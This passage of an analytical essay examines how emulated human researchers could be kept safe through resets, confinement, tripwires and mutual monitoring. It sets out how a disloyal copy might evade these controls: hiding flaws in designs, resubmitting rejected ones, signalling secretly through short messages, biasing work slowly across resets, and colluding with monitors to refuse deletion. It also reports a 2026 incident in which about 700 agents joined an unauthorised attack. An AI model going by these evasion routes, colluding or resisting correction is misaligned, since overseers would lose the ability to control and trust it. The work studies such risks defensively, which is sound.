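Resets are very valuable under the second assumption but disastrous under the third, because the overseers keep replacing a proven researcher with a beginner. Nobody knows which assumption is closest to the truth. Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders got worse as they gained power but not as they kept it. Indian politicians gained more from a later term than from their first, which suggests that the risk rises over time, while Hanson's point about older emulations suggests that it falls. The risk may also be present at the start, stay low for a long period and then grow as the researcher becomes bored, isolated or convinced of its own importance, in which case a run of intermediate length would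 be best.

A disloyal copy can do more harm the longer it stays in place, so the length of each run matters as well as the chance of betrayal. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year and a single run of 1,000 years, a disloyal researcher would be at work for an average of 368 years. If the same period were divided into one-year runs, disloyal copies would be at work for an average of about six months in total, because each run would end soon after the copy turned. This may be a better argument for resets than preventing drift, because it holds even if risk doesn't grow with time. Resets would also make slow plans, such as gradually winning the overseers' trust, very difficult. They would not stop a copy that needed only a week, or one that could recruit its successors through the notes.

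The figures also assume that the runs are independent. But the runs would start from the same mind, read the same notes and work on the same problem, so whatever turned one copy in its eighth month might well turn the next at the same point. The overseers could respond by ending runs after six months, but only if they had noticed what was happening.

Resets also remove changes that the overseers should welcome. After twenty years, a researcher might work out that the overseers' plan for the next AI system contains a fatal mistake. If the overseers treat the researcher's growing opposition as drift and restore the saved state, they lose the warning. They should at least read a run's objections before deleting it, and have somebody who didn't make the plan judge them.

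### Copies that are willing to be deleted

Frequent resets work best if the copies don't resist them. Shulman called a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the aims they share. Most people would find it hard to accept being deleted after an hour, but he thought some already have beliefs that would allow it, such as the view that a person survives as long as a saved state does. In a survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that these answers are weak evidence of how people would feel about copies that exist alongside them. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might accept dying for a country.

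Willing copies would be reliable in ways that human staff can't be. They would all begin with motives the overseers had tested, and none would last long enough to change much. They could trust one another without contracts or courts. Shulman imagines two hostile states letting joint teams of these copies inspect them for treaty breaches, because regular resets would keep the inspectors from taking home secrets that could help in an attack.

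The same qualities would make superorganisms frightening opponents. Shulman describes two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. For ordinary people, a 90% chance of death is a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could treat the loss as routine, since it deletes and replaces its members every day and would soon have the loser's resources to make more. Human tyrants have always had to worry that soldiers might refuse to shoot, but a superorganism could staff its army, police force and bureaucracy with copies of one saved state and replace each copy before it developed doubts.

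Overseers who relied on resets would therefore have a reason to choose people willing to die for the cause. This is dangerous, because the threat of deletion would not deter copies of such people from attempting a takeover they sincerely believed in. Leaving aside whether deletion wrongs the copies, it would be safer to choose someone who accepts short runs as a condition of the job but would not die for a belief about AI, though that person might come to resent the resets.

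Hanson doubted that superorganisms would be as effective as Shulman thought. In a 2011 reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that making only brief copies of one central mind would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The overseers would then have to choose one version for every task, and even the best all-round copy might be much worse at each task than a specialist.

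Hanson also thought shared values would be hard to maintain. Values tend to match closely within a single brain, less closely within a team or firm, and much less within a nation, which he takes as a sign that agreement gets harder to sustain as groups grow. Parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances may come to want different things, and finding and correcting every difference could take more effort than it was worth. Evolution and culture have also long shaped people for loyal teamwork, and pushing an emulation further in that direction might make it less mentally agile.

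Hanson's argument about innovation is the more serious one for safety research, which needs new ideas more than obedient workers. The overseers could keep ten saved states instead of one, each trained in a different part of the subject, but they would have to test all ten, which would cost roughly $1 billion to $4 billion for emulations at the memo's prices. His argument that shared values would be inefficient has less force here, because he was asking whether superorganisms would win in a competitive market. A project with a few hundred copies and a long lead could tolerate some inefficiency. Hanson also accepts that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would find it easier to share values, but he objects to the idea that this would extend to a whole civilisation.

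Hanson would rely on property, contracts and trade to get most of the benefits of cooperation. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 22*, a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he argues that people should care less about whether robots have the right values than about whether they share a law that both sides accept. An emulation could agree, before anyone started it, to begin with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Overseers could use such an agreement to set the length and budget of a run, and a researcher that had signed it would have fewer grounds for complaint. But someone has to enforce the agreement. Hanson pictured a society of many emulations with competing interests, in which a thief would face victims and police as fast as itself. A small group of copies run by slow human overseers would not face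 equally fast emulations with competing interests unless the overseers provided them.

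## Confinement and tripwires

Even a slow copy with a one-week run could do great harm if it had an open internet connection. Overseers could therefore confine it and set tripwires that halt the run automatically if it tries to escape or shows another sign of danger.

### Three levels of confinement

In *The Control Problem*, a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes physical from informational containment. Physical containment keeps an AI away from machinery and stops it from sending radio signals. Informational containment restricts what information can leave, for example by cutting the AI off from communications networks. His physical measures include a metal mesh around the computer, because software might be able to make the circuits it runs on give off radio waves. He points out that few people would have thought of that, so he wonders how many other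 gaps nobody has noticed.

Overseers could confine an emulated researcher at three levels, each of which keeps the restrictions of the level above it:

| Level | What the researcher has | Research that becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Computers inside the laboratory, and whatever the overseers bring in | Studying AI systems that run on other companies' computers, or watching how the public uses them |
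| Read-only library | A fixed collection of papers, data and software | Testing ideas on systems newer than the collection, gathering new data, asking an author what a paper means |
| Single reviewed channel | The library, and one route by which approved documents can leave | Any project whose result a reviewer can't read, such as a trained model |

Of the confinement measures, cutting off network access hinders research the least. The research agents in the study by Chen and colleagues spent much of their time training small models, and overseers could supply the computers for that inside the laboratory. Losing the network would hinder research on the most advanced systems more, because their owners rarely share copies. A company that emulated its own researchers could bring its models into the laboratory.

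A library would go out of date slowly. A researcher running a thousand times faster than normal would wait 82 subjective years between monthly deliveries, but would miss only a month's worth of new papers in that time. The main difficulty would be questions that no existing paper answers. For example, the researcher could spend decades theorising about how people react to a new kind of AI assistant, when an afternoon with 20 volunteers would settle the question.

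Overseers might also want to leave dangerous subjects out of the library. Bostrom doubts that this would contain a superintelligence, since any fact can turn out to be relevant to any subject, and even the choice of books reveals something about the people who chose them. An emulated researcher is probably less ingenious than a superintelligence, but it starts with an expert's memories, which may include helping to design the confinement.

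The single channel rules out sending trained models, because a model consists of billions of numbers that no reviewer can read. The researcher could still send a written recipe for people outside to train one. Bostrom also considers narrower channels. Plain text would make it harder to manipulate the reader with sounds and images, and a still narrower channel would allow only yes-or-no answers. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one yes-or-no answer's worth of information per letter, so extracting a ten-page paper of about 30,000 characters that way would take something like 30,000 questions. Complete isolation would make the researcher useless, and it would end as soon as anyone observed the computer, since even its power consumption reveals something about what is happening inside.

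Bostrom still recommends physical confinement as an extra precaution. It is easy to set up, works alongside most other safeguards and is unlikely to cause a disaster that wouldn't have happened anyway, though it may make people overconfident. It also costs time. *Superintelligence 13 capability control methods*, the notes and comments of an online group that read his book, raises the worry that confinement only stalls an AI until somebody less careful builds an unconfined one. A commenter there adds that a confined AI's success might persuade rivals that they could manage with weaker confinement. (It might also wrong the copy. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, count the mistreatment of AI systems that deserve moral concern as one of two dangers that developers should avoid, alongside unsafe AI.)

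### The work itself carries the power

Confinement can stop an emulated researcher from acting directly on the outside world, but it would do much less to prevent harm from designs that its overseers take out and build. The most important of these would be a design for the safe AGI that Salamon hoped emulations could help to build. Overseers would build that system, give it computers and perhaps connect it to the networks that they had kept from its designer. If the design favoured the designer, confinement would protect nobody, even if the designer never escaped.

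Confinement is still useful despite this argument. Without it, the overseers would have to watch for a disloyal copy stealing money, contacting allies or having itself copied elsewhere, whereas a confined copy has to get its plan past a reviewer. The overseers' safety then depends on how good the review is, and stricter confinement doesn't improve the review.

Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considers having emulations that nobody fully trusts work on better ones. This wouldn't necessarily make their work easier to check, because the product would be another mind, which could be as hard to inspect as an AI system.

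Overseers can check a researcher's design before they build it, and checking a design is often much easier than inventing one. Anyone can confirm in a minute that a key opens a lock, even if the key took all day to make. How much checking helps depends on what the researcher sends out.

Suppose the researcher proves that an AI system built in a certain way will never take an action on a forbidden list. If the proof is in a formal language, a small, well-tested program can check every step, whatever the researcher's motives. But the program can't check whether the theorem covers the right things. The list may omit an action the overseers would have forbidden, or the proof may assume something false about the computer. Reviewers would have to read the definitions and assumptions themselves, but these might fill only two pages when the proof fills 50.

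Reviewers can't verify a training method line by line, but they can try it. In the experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 produced about 2,400 training examples, which a reviewer could read in 80 hours at two minutes each. That would catch an openly harmful example, but it wouldn't show what a model learns from all 2,400 together. The reviewers would also have to train a small model and test it. Their tests cover only what they thought to measure, and a larger model may behave differently. A commenter in the reading group describes how an AI could pass every check while a harmless strategy still worked best, then switch to a harmful one between two checks, when it became capable enough for the harmful one to work better. Reviewers could reduce the danger by having another team rebuild the method from its description, leaving out any ingredient whose purpose nobody could explain.

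Suppose an emulated researcher advises its overseers to release their AI system now, before a rival releases a more dangerous one. Reviewers can check the facts it cites about the rival, but they can't observe the results of both releasing and waiting, and the overseers will learn whether the advice was good only after they have acted on it. The overseers could favour recommendations that are easy to reverse, and distrust any that would give the researcher more computing power or more copies. Beyond that, they would be relying on the researcher's judgement and honesty, which confinement was supposed to make unnecessary.

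So confinement works well for proofs, moderately well for training methods and badly for strategy. Yudkowsky thinks this pattern is fatal. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that no output people can check would be powerful enough to save the world, and that the world is too complicated for anyone to work out the effects of an AI's plans in advance. This seems too strong for proofs, because a proof about the right property could be easy to check and extremely valuable. But nobody has yet defined "safe" precisely enough to prove that a powerful AI system is safe, and until somebody does, the most useful outputs will probably be harder to check.

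The success of a review also depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of deliberately flawed designs, which sounds good. If they merely send each one back for correction, a disloyal researcher who submits 20 flawed designs has a

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

chance of getting at least one accepted. Overseers could end the run of anyone they caught, but honest researchers make mistakes all the time, and a good deliberate flaw would look like one of those. The 95% would be hard to measure, too. Reviewers who practise on honest mistakes will overestimate their success, because honest mistakes turn up in random places and a deliberate one turns up wherever its author thinks the reviewers are weakest.

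### Can isolated researchers solve the problem?

Some critics argue that confined researchers wouldn't produce much worth reviewing. They think AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) is too hard for a small, isolated group, while a group that openly discusses how advanced AI works will help other people build it. They point out that neither approach has solved the problem. But a failure shared by both approaches is weak evidence against isolation in particular, especially since no isolated group has had centuries to try.

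Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a hopeful example from mathematics. Wiles worked on it for about seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in 1993. A colleague checking the manuscript then found a serious gap, which Wiles repaired the following year with the help of Richard Taylor, a former student. Wiles's working conditions were close to a library and a single reviewed channel, and they were enough for nearly all of the proof. But the repair also required criticism to come back through the channel and a second person to help.

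Scientists at Los Alamos also worked in isolation, designing the first atomic bombs behind fences and under censorship. But the laboratory had thousands of staff, its own experiments and a director, Robert Oppenheimer, who insisted that the scientists discuss their work freely with one another. Even a thousand copies of one researcher would lack the variety of that staff.

Isolation might also change how the researchers see the people outside. Copies with only one another for company could come to blame the overseers for every delay and refusal, and unlike a submarine crew, they could not look forward to going home. Overseers should fear a close-knit group that distrusts everyone outside it.

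Supervision might harm the research even if isolation didn't. Bostrom warns that intensive oversight of human staff can discourage creativity and independent thought. A researcher who knows that a reviewer will read everything may stop writing down half-formed ideas, particularly ones the overseers would dislike. Overseers could give the researcher a private notebook that stays inside the confined environment and that nobody reads unless a tripwire halts the run. They would learn less about the researcher from day to day but might get better research.

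In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment would be impossible for human scientists who had "100 years to solve it using unlimited retries". Emulated researchers running a thousand times faster than humans could have the hundred years in about five weeks, but confined ones would not have unlimited retries. They could fail safely with small AI systems as often as their computers allowed. A full trial, however, means letting a powerful system act in the world, and each one would have to wait for approval from a reviewer who may have good reason to refuse. Science usually learns a great deal from full-scale failures, but confined researchers would have to get the first powerful system right after testing only small ones.

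### What should set off an alarm

Bostrom defines a tripwire as a mechanism that tests a system, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts it down on finding signs of dangerous activity. People can then study the recordings and decide whether to change something, restart the system or abandon the project. (The word has a different meaning in AI policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for a level of capability at which a developer would have to carry out a precaution it had promised in advance.)

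He describes tripwires for behaviour, ability and content. A behavioural tripwire responds to what the system does, such as trying to send a radio signal. Overseers can add bait, like a fake network socket that leads only to a shutdown switch. An ability tripwire goes off if regular tests show that the system is improving unexpectedly fast or approaching a dangerous level of skill. A content tripwire responds to the system's internal workings, such as a change in how it represents its goals.

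Bostrom doubts that tripwires could contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way round anything people devised. Tripwires have a better chance with an emulated researcher, which has a human mind, however fast it runs. It would probably recognise bait, since an AI safety researcher is likely to have read Bostrom. Content tripwires would be hard to build for a brain emulation, because nobody designed its wiring and its values may be spread throughout it. Behaviour is easier to watch, and people have long experience of judging one another by it.

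Some signs that would suit a human-like mind are:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How often a loyal researcher would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting to alter its own software | Almost none, if the rules forbid it | Very rarely |
| Asking for resources without explaining why | Haste, or an idea it can't yet put into words | Fairly often |
| Suddenly improving at something outside its work | A new hobby | Sometimes |
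| Growing hostile to the overseers | The overseers have treated it badly | Often, in a long run |

Overseers should halt an emulation immediately if it tries to alter itself. At the workshop that Wiley summarised, Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations that study existential risk, wondered whether an emulation might gain some advantage by sacrificing part of its humanity. A researcher under pressure to produce results might first remove its need for sleep, then its boredom, then its discomfort about deceiving a colleague. Evolution has made brains fairly resistant to ageing and minor injury, but there was no selection pressure for resistance to editing. A small tumour or the wrong drug can change how a person treats others, so even a well-meant edit could change a trustworthy researcher so much that the overseers' vetting no longer applied.

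Hostility is a much worse tripwire. Most people would sometimes resent being confined, and if overseers halted a copy's run whenever it complained, it would have a strong reason to stop complaining. The overseers would then lose one of their best sources of information about its state of mind. They would do better to record such feelings and ask the copy about them.

The Carnegie Endowment's proposal for capability levels could also help with ability tripwires. It would pair each level with a "limit eval", the hardest test that could in principle inform the decision, such as checking whether an AI model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Overseers could run quick tests of a copy's skills every subjective month and save the limit eval for a copy whose results had jumped.

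### The alarm load

Suppose that each copy sets off one false alarm in a subjective year, which would be a good record for a system that watches someone constantly. With 1,000 copies at a thousandfold speed-up,

1,000 copies × 1,000 subjective years ÷ 365 days ≈ 2,740 false alarms a calendar day,

or one every 32 seconds. If it takes an hour to look into each, the overseers need about 340 people on eight-hour shifts every day of the year, just to deal with loyal researchers.

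Suppose also that real danger is much rarer and sets off one alarm in 10,000 subjective years. Smaller and slower projects would then have a far lighter load:

| Project | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies at fivefold speed | 1 a week | 1 in 200 years |
| 100 copies at hundredfold speed | 27 a day | 1 a year |
| 1,000 copies at thousandfold speed | 2,740 a day | 1 every 3.7 days |

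In each of these projects, only one alarm in about 10,000 is real. An investigator who handled eight a day for 230 days a year would see a real one about every five and a half years. After the first thousand false alarms, few investigators would have the discipline to take the next one seriously.

The amount of research lost to false alarms depends on how many copies each alarm pauses. If an alarm pauses only the copy that caused it, that copy runs for nearly nine hours between false alarms and then waits an hour, so the project loses about 10% of its work. If every alarm pauses all 1,000 copies for an hour, they run for 32 seconds at a time, and the effective speed-up falls from 1,000 to about nine. The overseers could hardly pause every copy at every alarm, even though copies of one person might well all be going wrong for the same reason.

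They could watch the total instead. About 114 alarms an hour is normal at this rate, and if the alarms are independent, chance alone would almost never produce 200. Such a jump means something has affected many copies at once, perhaps a faulty update or a persuasive argument, and would justify pausing them all.

Less sensitive tripwires would reduce the load, but they would remove real alarms along with false ones. Overseers would do better to choose signs that loyal researchers rarely show. If automatic halts covered only acts like self-alteration, and false alarms fell to one in 100 subjective years, the largest project would have 27 false alarms a day, which four or five people could investigate properly. Signs like unexplained requests could go into a slower review that doesn't halt anyone. Other copies could sort these signs at full speed, if the overseers trusted them to do it.

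### After the alarm

Pausing should be automatic, because a copy running at a thousandfold speed-up lives through nearly three hours in the ten seconds an overseer might take to find the button. Pausing also does little harm to an innocent researcher, who would notice only that the clock had jumped. And it preserves evidence that a human employee under suspicion could destroy, because a paused copy stays exactly as it was when the alarm went off.

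The overseers then have to find out why the alarm went off. They can read the records and ask the copy for an explanation, though a disloyal copy would have prepared a convincing answer. A better method is to start fresh copies from the saved state and put them in the same situation. If most of them also make the unexplained request, the cause is probably the situation or the researcher's original character. If none of them does, something changed during the run. If the overseers kept saved states from the run, they can restart the copy from successively earlier points to find out when the change happened. At the prices estimated for early emulations, they could afford these tests only for serious alarms.

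If the explanation holds up, the copy continues from where it stopped, and the overseers correct the tripwire. If they can't tell, they should reset the copy and lose some research. If they find that the copy meant harm, they must end the run and decide whether to retire the saved state as well. Retiring it would stop every other copy of that person, possibly the whole project, so there will be strong pressure to blame the single run. The fresh copies also help here, because a fault they share can't have come from the run.

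Bostrom stresses that a tripwire is only as useful as the response to it. If impatient managers switch the system back on, or make a token change to stop the alarm from sounding again, they gain no safety even though the tripwire worked. A summary of his chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also notes that developers may lose patience when repeated halts delay their work. Token changes could make matters worse, because adjusting a copy until the alarms stop, like correcting it until it passes its tests, may only teach it to hide the warning signs.

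For that reason, the people who want the research should not be able to overrule an alarm. A commenter in the reading group proposes that a separate team, rather than the one developing an AI, should be responsible for judging its risks. For emulated researchers, this suggests that any overseer should be able to pause a run alone, but restarting one after a serious alarm should require the agreement of someone whose job doesn't depend on the results. The copy could submit a statement but would have no vote. The independent team should also see whatever the copy was arguing at the time, since an overseer who disliked its conclusions could otherwise use an alarm to silence it.

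Even a careful panel would make mistakes. If the largest project had 100 real alarms a year and the panel wrongly cleared 5% of them, it would send five dangerous copies back to work. Time pressure would make its decisions harder. The researchers would lose six subjective weeks for every hour of pause, so if a rival seemed to be weeks from releasing a dangerous AI system, the overseers would want to restart at once. A disloyal copy that knew this would choose that moment to act. The overseers should therefore set a minimum length for pauses before the project begins, while nobody is in a hurry, and give no one the authority to shorten it.

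## Having the researchers monitor one another

A thousand researchers running a thousand times faster than normal would write far more in a day than any human staff could read. If each wrote 2,000 words in a subjective day, the total would be

1,000 researchers × 1,000 subjective days × 2,000 words = 2 billion words a calendar day.

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the overseers would need nearly 17,000 human readers. Seventeen emulated monitors, running at the same speed as the researchers, could do the same reading. Understanding takes longer than reading, but even if it took six times as long, 100 monitors would be enough.

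Monitors also have to react quickly. By the time a human notices a theft ten minutes after it starts, a fast copy has had a week of its own time to finish it. Shulman thought governments might struggle to enforce rules on emulations without emulated police. The problem would be much smaller at first. Ten emulations running at five times human speed would write 100,000 words a day, which one diligent person could read.

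Overseers would have to trust the monitors, but could give them less power than they give the researchers. A monitor must be able to read work and halt it, but doesn't need to design anything, send anything out of the laboratory or start new copies. A disloyal monitor acting alone could only halt honest work or keep quiet about dishonest work, and keeping quiet is dangerous only if a researcher is also disloyal. The overseers therefore need monitors who are unlikely to be disloyal at the same time and in the same way as the researchers they watch.

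### Copies, colleagues and rivals

Copies of the researcher would be the best-informed monitors. They would follow a half-finished argument, know which mistakes the researcher usually makes, and notice when a paragraph sounded out of character. The overseers would also need to vet only one person, but the monitors would share any fault in the saved state they were copied from.

Copies of other people would understand the work less well, and if Hanson is right about clans, each might be more willing to report a stranger than a copy of itself. They would probably also come from the same small field and share teachers and opinions about which dangers matter.

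The overseers could instead take monitors from parties that distrust each other, such as two AI companies and a government. Each monitor would have a reason to look for flaws that favoured another party, but also to make false accusations and steal ideas. The arrangement also needs a deal between rivals, and a country that hoped to use a lead like the one in Salamon's example would be unlikely to let the others read the results. Rivals who could agree to share a laboratory might also be able to agree to slow down, which would reduce their need for a thousandfold speed-up.

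A simple model shows why the choice of monitors matters more than their number. Suppose a researcher hides a flaw in a design, and any one monitor has a 20% chance of saying nothing, whether from failing to see the flaw or from sympathy. Let s be the chance that something silences all the monitors together, such as an argument that convinces everyone. Let q be the chance that a monitor stays silent otherwise, and k the number of monitors. Then

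chance that nobody speaks = s + (1 − s) × qᵏ.

| How the monitors decide | 1 monitor | 3 monitors | 5 monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always alike | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Separately, except for a 5% chance that something silences them all | 20% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Entirely separately | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

Copies of one person who had read the same documents would be close to the top row, where extra monitors are wasted. Copies of different people might be near the middle row, though the 5% is only an illustration. In that row, going from one monitor to three helps a great deal, but going from three to five hardly helps. The bottom row is unrealistic because a cleverly hidden flaw could escape every monitor.

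In the table, one monitor is enough to raise the alarm. If each of three monitors wrongly objects to 1% of honest designs, about 3% of honest designs will set off the alarm. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut that to 0.03%, but would raise the chance of missing a real flaw from 0.8% to 10.4%, even if the monitors decided independently. Since a pause does an honest researcher little harm, overseers should usually let any one monitor call a pause.

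### Joint monitoring teams

Shulman worked out in some detail how the joint inspection teams mentioned earlier would operate. He meant them for treaties between hostile states, but a laboratory could follow the same steps:

1. Each party supplies copies of its own emulation, so every team has a member from every lineage (a lineage is all the copies descended from one original).
2. The team runs inside a program whose code all the parties can read, and which protects its members from tampering.
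3. All the members see the same information, and they observe and test everybody whom the treaty covers.
4. Each member has its own way of alerting the outside world, which the others can't block.
5. Members can send only short, public messages, which leaves little room for codes.
6. The parties regularly return the members to their saved states.

Most of the protection comes from giving each party's monitors their own alarm. A researcher who wanted to break the rules would then have to win over a monitor from every party, including parties that the violation would hurt. If everyone shared one alarm, the researcher would only have to win over whoever controlled it.

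Limiting monitors to short messages makes it harder, but not impossible, for them to send their own parties the secrets they see. A monitor that sends one of four fixed words every subjective hour could send two bits an hour, or 4,000 bits in a working year of 2,000 hours. At Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, that is roughly 700 words of English, enough to describe an important discovery. But an honest monitor would send the word for "nothing wrong" nearly every time. A monitor using the words as a code would keep publicly reporting doubts that nobody else had, and the other parties would want to know why.

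Resetting a monitor keeps it from passing secrets to its own party, but also erases its memory of what it saw the week before, so it could miss gradual misconduct. A researcher could bias a design through fifty small choices over a year, none of which would look suspicious to a monitor that had started work that morning. The laboratory would need at least some monitors with longer memories. Those monitors should have no contact with their own parties until they are reset, and somebody else should watch them for signs of sympathy with the researchers.

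The arrangement also depends on the computer running the program that the parties approved. Every party can read the program's code, but whoever owns the hardware could show them that code while running a different program. People from each party would have to inspect and guard the machines together, and these guards would have ordinary human weaknesses.

A more basic limit of rivalry is that it gives good protection against one party cheating another, but much less against the copies acting together against living people. Monitors from two hostile companies have opposite interests in which company wins, but they may share an interest in longer runs, more computing and a guarantee against deletion. If a researcher proposed that all the copies refuse to be reset, the rival company's monitor might have as much to gain as anyone.

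### Supervisors who know less than the people they supervise

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses a related idea, institution design, as a way to keep a group of emulations safe while making its members more capable. The overseers could begin with copies they had reason to trust and enhance a few of them slightly. The unaltered copies would test the enhanced ones and watch them at work, and the overseers would approve the next enhancement only if nothing had gone wrong. Less capable copies would thus supervise more capable ones, the reverse of what most companies aim for.

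The arrangement keeps authority with the minds that have changed least. That would be useful even if the project never enhanced anyone, because experience also changes people. A researcher who has been in charge for twenty subjective years could answer to copies started last week, who have the original's values and aren't yet used to being obeyed.

New copies would not understand much of a twenty-year veteran's work, but *AGI and Lock-in* points out that supervisors with less context can prevent catastrophic actions even if they can't judge every ordinary one. A bank clerk can refuse a transfer that exceeds a trader's limit without following the trader's strategy. Similarly, a new copy could refuse a request for a connection to an outside network, whatever the reason given. But the copy would be little use for deciding whether the veteran's latest theorem covers the right cases, and much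 of a researcher's power lies in such details, as argued in the previous section.

The veteran would also know how to persuade a new copy, because it was once one itself. The overseers could show the supervisors the veteran's actions but not its explanations, and have a person or a copy of someone else answer the supervisors' questions.

### When the monitor agrees with the offender

The main objection to using copies of the researcher as monitors is that they would want the same things as the researcher. They would share any ambition the researcher had before copying, and an argument that convinced the researcher that attempting a takeover was right would probably convince them too. A monitor might then stay silent because it believed the takeover was right, even if it and the researcher had never discussed it.

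AI agents have already colluded on a large scale. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in contact with one another joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. HuffPost's *Τα λογισμικά προγράμματα AI μιλούν και επικοινωνούν χωρίς ανθρώπινη παρέμβαση* reports that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and, with few exceptions, took part anyway.

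Most of these agents probably had the same starting point, as copies of a person made from one saved state would. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff member Ryan Greenblatt worked on the investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest presumably came from a single internal model. But that model wasn't an imitation of any individual, and it had no colleagues to disappoint or reputation to lose. Nobody had appointed any of the agents to watch the others, either. The incident shows how readily copies of one system can join a shared project, but not what would have happened if fifty of them had been given the job of stopping it.

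Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the records, because people could not have read them in the time available. The model was therefore investigating an incident in which other copies of it had taken part. The investigators didn't notice it lying but weren't confident that they would have. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, though he thinks investigators probably will have one in the future.

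The usual reply to the objection is that copies needn't stay identical. Overseers can give them different jobs, tell them different things, or start them from different saved states. How much this helps depends on what has gone wrong with the researcher.

A copy assigned to monitor the others looks for different things than it would as a researcher, just as a lawyer asked to attack a contract will find problems that the same lawyer would have missed when drafting it. Monitoring should therefore help with honest mistakes and with flaws that the monitor would condemn on seeing them. It does little about a shared wish for power, since the monitor has the same wish and a new opportunity to act on it.

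Giving copies different information is a better defence against a sincere takeover. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting several fresh copies when an important decision comes up, informing each in a different way, letting some of them advise on how to inform the others, and then having them all discuss the question. Suppose six copies hear the researcher's case from the researcher, and six hear a critic's account first. If only the first six are convinced, the case's persuasiveness depends on how it was presented. If all twelve are convinced, the argument may be good, or this particular person may be susceptible to it, and the overseers would need copies of other people to find out which.

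Using an older saved state of a researcher as the monitor helps most against corruption by power, because a copy saved before the researcher took charge hasn't been corrupted yet. But it would still have any ambition or dormant liking for power that the vetting missed, and only a copy of someone else could be free of that.

Overseers could test whether a monitor favours its own copies by showing it 200 faked offences, half apparently committed by copies of itself and half by copies of other people, and resetting it after each one. If it reported 90 of the 100 offences by others but only 70 of the 100 by its own copies, the gap would be too large to be explained by chance, provided the cases were varied enough to count as independent. A monitor that suspected a test might report every offence, so a small gap would be less informative than a large one.

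### Auditors and neighbours on Indonesian roads

Experiments on people can help to show whether outsiders or peers make better monitors. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared the two in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers.

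Olken chose some villages at random and had officials tell them, before construction began, that government auditors would definitely come. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%. In other villages, also chosen at random, his staff handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which the team had to account for its spending. In a further group, villagers received an invitation and an anonymous comment form.

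To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel was there. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short roads, under supervision, to learn how much material disappears without theft. He then compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent.

In villages without the promised audit, about 28% of the money for the road was missing, compared with about 19% in audited villages. Most of the money that would have disappeared still did, even though the team knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually procedural, like an incomplete ledger or a missing receipt, and rarely proved theft. Monitors of emulated researchers may well find plenty of unexplained decisions too, and have difficulty proving that any of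 them was dishonest.

The audits also seem to have shifted some of the corruption into hiring. The auditors didn't check who got the jobs, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones. The average household had a 30% chance of working on it. Olken thinks that nepotism may have replaced theft, though he concedes that a team facing an audit might have wanted workers it could rely on. A researcher who knew that monitors were checking its use of computing might similarly try to influence something they weren't checking, such as which problems its colleagues worked on.

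The neighbours did worse than the auditors on average. Invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but their effect on the total amount missing was too small to distinguish from zero. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method of estimation, but had no visible effect on missing materials, even though villagers apparently knew more about the materials than about the wages. This is probably because a worker who exposed stolen wages could hope to get his own money back, while the benefit of exposing stolen gravel was a slightly better road shared with everyone else.

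That finding is directly relevant to copies monitoring one another. They would probably report a colleague who took their computing time or claimed credit for their ideas. But a colleague who slanted the design of the next AI system wouldn't harm them personally and might benefit them. The loss would fall on living people outside, who wouldn't be present when the copies discussed the design.

The comment forms reduced the missing share by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points when schools distributed them, but there was no detectable reduction when neighbourhood heads did. The comments on the forms the heads distributed were also kinder, even though more money was missing. The heads had probably given the forms to their friends. In a laboratory, the copy that coordinates the research would be in the neighbourhood head's position, so the overseers should choose at random which copies to question,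 and question them directly.

Using both kinds of monitoring may not give the full benefits of each. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, returned to Olken's experiment and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. They think that people make less effort to watch their officials when someone competent is already doing it. If overseers added a team of outside monitors, copies that knew about it might likewise watch one another less closely.

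### What the offender has to lose

Monitoring deters people only if being caught has consequences for them. Indonesian village heads rarely went to prison for stealing road funds, but they could lose an election. Olken estimated that only about 6% of the money was missing in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years.

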